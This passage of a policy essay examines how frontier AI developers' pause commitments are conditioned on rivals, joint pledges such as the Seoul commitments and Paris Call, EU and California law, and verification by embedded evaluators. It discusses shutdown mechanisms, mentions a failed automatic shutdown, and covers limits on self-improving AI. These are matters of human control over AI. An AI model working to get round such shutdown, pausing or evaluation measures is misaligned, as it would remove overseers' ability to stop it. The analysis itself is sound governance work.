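To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can notice if it is missing, while OpenAI judges the others itself.

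OpenAI's exit is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's safeguards apply unless the company has evidence that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if the company has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals have behaved well. When little is known about the rivals, only OpenAI's rule still holds. The outcome then depends on the default, as it does for suspensions that lapse on a set date when evidence is scarce.

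eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. The safety cases and reviews it introduced in November may matter more than the wording about rivals.

### Promises made together

If the problem with pausing is that rivals continue, developers could promise to pause together. Of the four joint texts that come up most often in this debate, only the Seoul commitments include a promise by developers to stop.

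| Text | What it asks for or promises | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The end of the period |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No development or release if a company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | Safeguards that bring the risk below the threshold |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | None |
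| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ways to shut models down, some outside testing and shared alerts about incidents | None |

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking developers to pause for six months and spend that time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The length of the pause did not depend on whether they finished, so a developer could have resumed on schedule without doing any of this work. No major developer adopted the pause.

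The Seoul commitments come closest to a real restart condition. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed at a summit in South Korea that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has crossed one. The commitments also contain no general exception for a company whose rivals are careless, so they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2026 position that it can't promise to keep risk low regardless of what others do. Anthropic could argue that it has only changed how it defines an intolerable risk.

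The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* gave a higher figure and noted that senior executives had also signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI cautiously endorsed the idea, writing that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

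The Paris Call of 9 November has broader support, from six governments and ten companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, which is useful because a developer can't keep a pause if it can't stop its systems, as OpenAI found when its automatic shutdown failed in September. But they agreed no common limit on risk and no deadlines, and did not say when anyone should use the mechanisms.

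In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to go further and set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work. They wanted coordination to continue until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. This condition at least depends on safety rather than a set date, though someone would still have to decide how to measure that progress.

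### What the law can compel

The EU has the clearest power to take a frontier model off the market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

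The article sets out no procedure for a model's return, but it lets a developer propose measures to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This could serve as a return procedure, with written terms that the developer could not quietly reinterpret. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so the Commission would find it harder to stop a training run in California.

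The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance with the Act, goes further. Its signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If they haven't, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, but losing its lead does not by itself release it from these commitments.

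California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no official the power to stop a model. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A promise to pause becomes enforceable if a developer puts it in that framework. However, the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law may discourage firm promises, since including one exposes the developer to fines for breaking it. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy would probably not violate the law by itself.

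Congress has passed no law specifying when a frontier developer must stop. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems. Reason and Newsweek reported that it was not law in early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Casar has said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI will be a priority in the next Congress.

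Without such a law, the government has improvised, as it did with the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Amodei now wants it to have explicit power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. He also thinks that complying with such a law should not protect a company from being sued, and Mowshowitz supports this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Such liability would give developers some of the credibility that Schelling thought a company gains from the right to be sued.

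### Does a lone pause make the world safer?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the heads of the leading developers were saying that AI might have to slow down but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Their argument is partly about self-interest and partly moral, since everyone may be worse off if the most careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead.

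Whether this is right depends on whether the careful developer's system would replace the careless rival's or run alongside it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful developer's has a 4 percent chance. If the careful developer can prevent the rival's system from ever running by finishing first, continuing reduces the total risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. But if both systems end up running and could fail independently, continuing raises the total risk to 13.6 percent. To justify continuing, the careful developer would then have to reduce the rival's risk to below 6.25 percent through its research or its example.

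Anthropic's case rests largely on this kind of influence. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company attract talented staff and other companies copy those practices. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but he acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz focuses on the last point. If a developer can set an example from second place, it loses less by pausing than the argument against lone pauses suggests. Nobody has measured how much influence a developer loses when it falls behind, and this seems to me the weakest part of the case for continuing.

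A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for three months without falling behind. One of the two rules in Anthropic's policy reflects this reasoning by requiring a delay only while the company believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks without anyone else stopping. They don't show that it could stop for a year, which a hard alignment problem might require.

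Opponents of conditional promises reply that there will always be a rival. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies. Suppose it had five competitors and was 90 percent confident that each had strong safeguards. If its judgements about them were independent, it would be only 59 percent confident that all five did, which is hardly strong evidence. A promise with this condition could remain in force for years without requiring anything.

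I think the critics are right about the wording, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone for a long time is dangerous. A developer can make an exception for careless rivals without making its commitment depend on proof that every rival is careful. OpenAI's clause, though vague, is an example.

### Pausing on condition that others pause

A developer can also promise to pause if its rivals do. If two developers both make this promise, they can both carry on without breaking it, because each is waiting for the other to pause. A joint agreement can solve this by taking effect for everyone once a stated group has signed, as many treaties do, so that no developer has to pause first.

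Ending such a pause is more difficult. If each company may resume as soon as another does, the most impatient one decides when the pause ends for all of them, even if no company has made its models safer. A restart condition based on safety would have to apply to each company separately, and the others would have to stay paused after one resumed with good evidence of safety. Competitors may find that hard to accept. They would also need legal advice, since an agreement among rivals to hold back products could raise antitrust problems.

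Outside verification would make a joint pause more credible, because companies could stop relying on rumours about one another's progress. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require them throughout the industry. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a training run had stopped, which outsiders could not do for OpenAI in 2026. It would be harder to confirm that research had slowed, since staff can use small experiments to develop better training methods while large runs are paused.

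An evaluator at one company is of limited use to its rivals, because each developer needs to know whether the others are keeping their commitments. Evaluators would have to be at every developer and have the right to report breaches. They would also need the right to report on any restart. Otherwise they could verify that a company had stopped without anyone learning whether it had fixed the problem.

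Anthropic CEO Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" that would legally require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The proposed legal wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic will impose on itself. This gap is consistent with the company's claim that competition limits what it can do, but one would also expect it from a company that prefers to postpone the more burdensome restriction.

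A waiting period gives evaluators time to find problems, but unless the law also lets someone extend it, the model can go into use when the period ends even if they have found some. An American law also would not bind developers in China. Amodei proposes continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with the Chinese government. As a first step, the two countries plan to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. One government could use it to warn the other about a dangerous model, but not to check that the other's developers had stopped.
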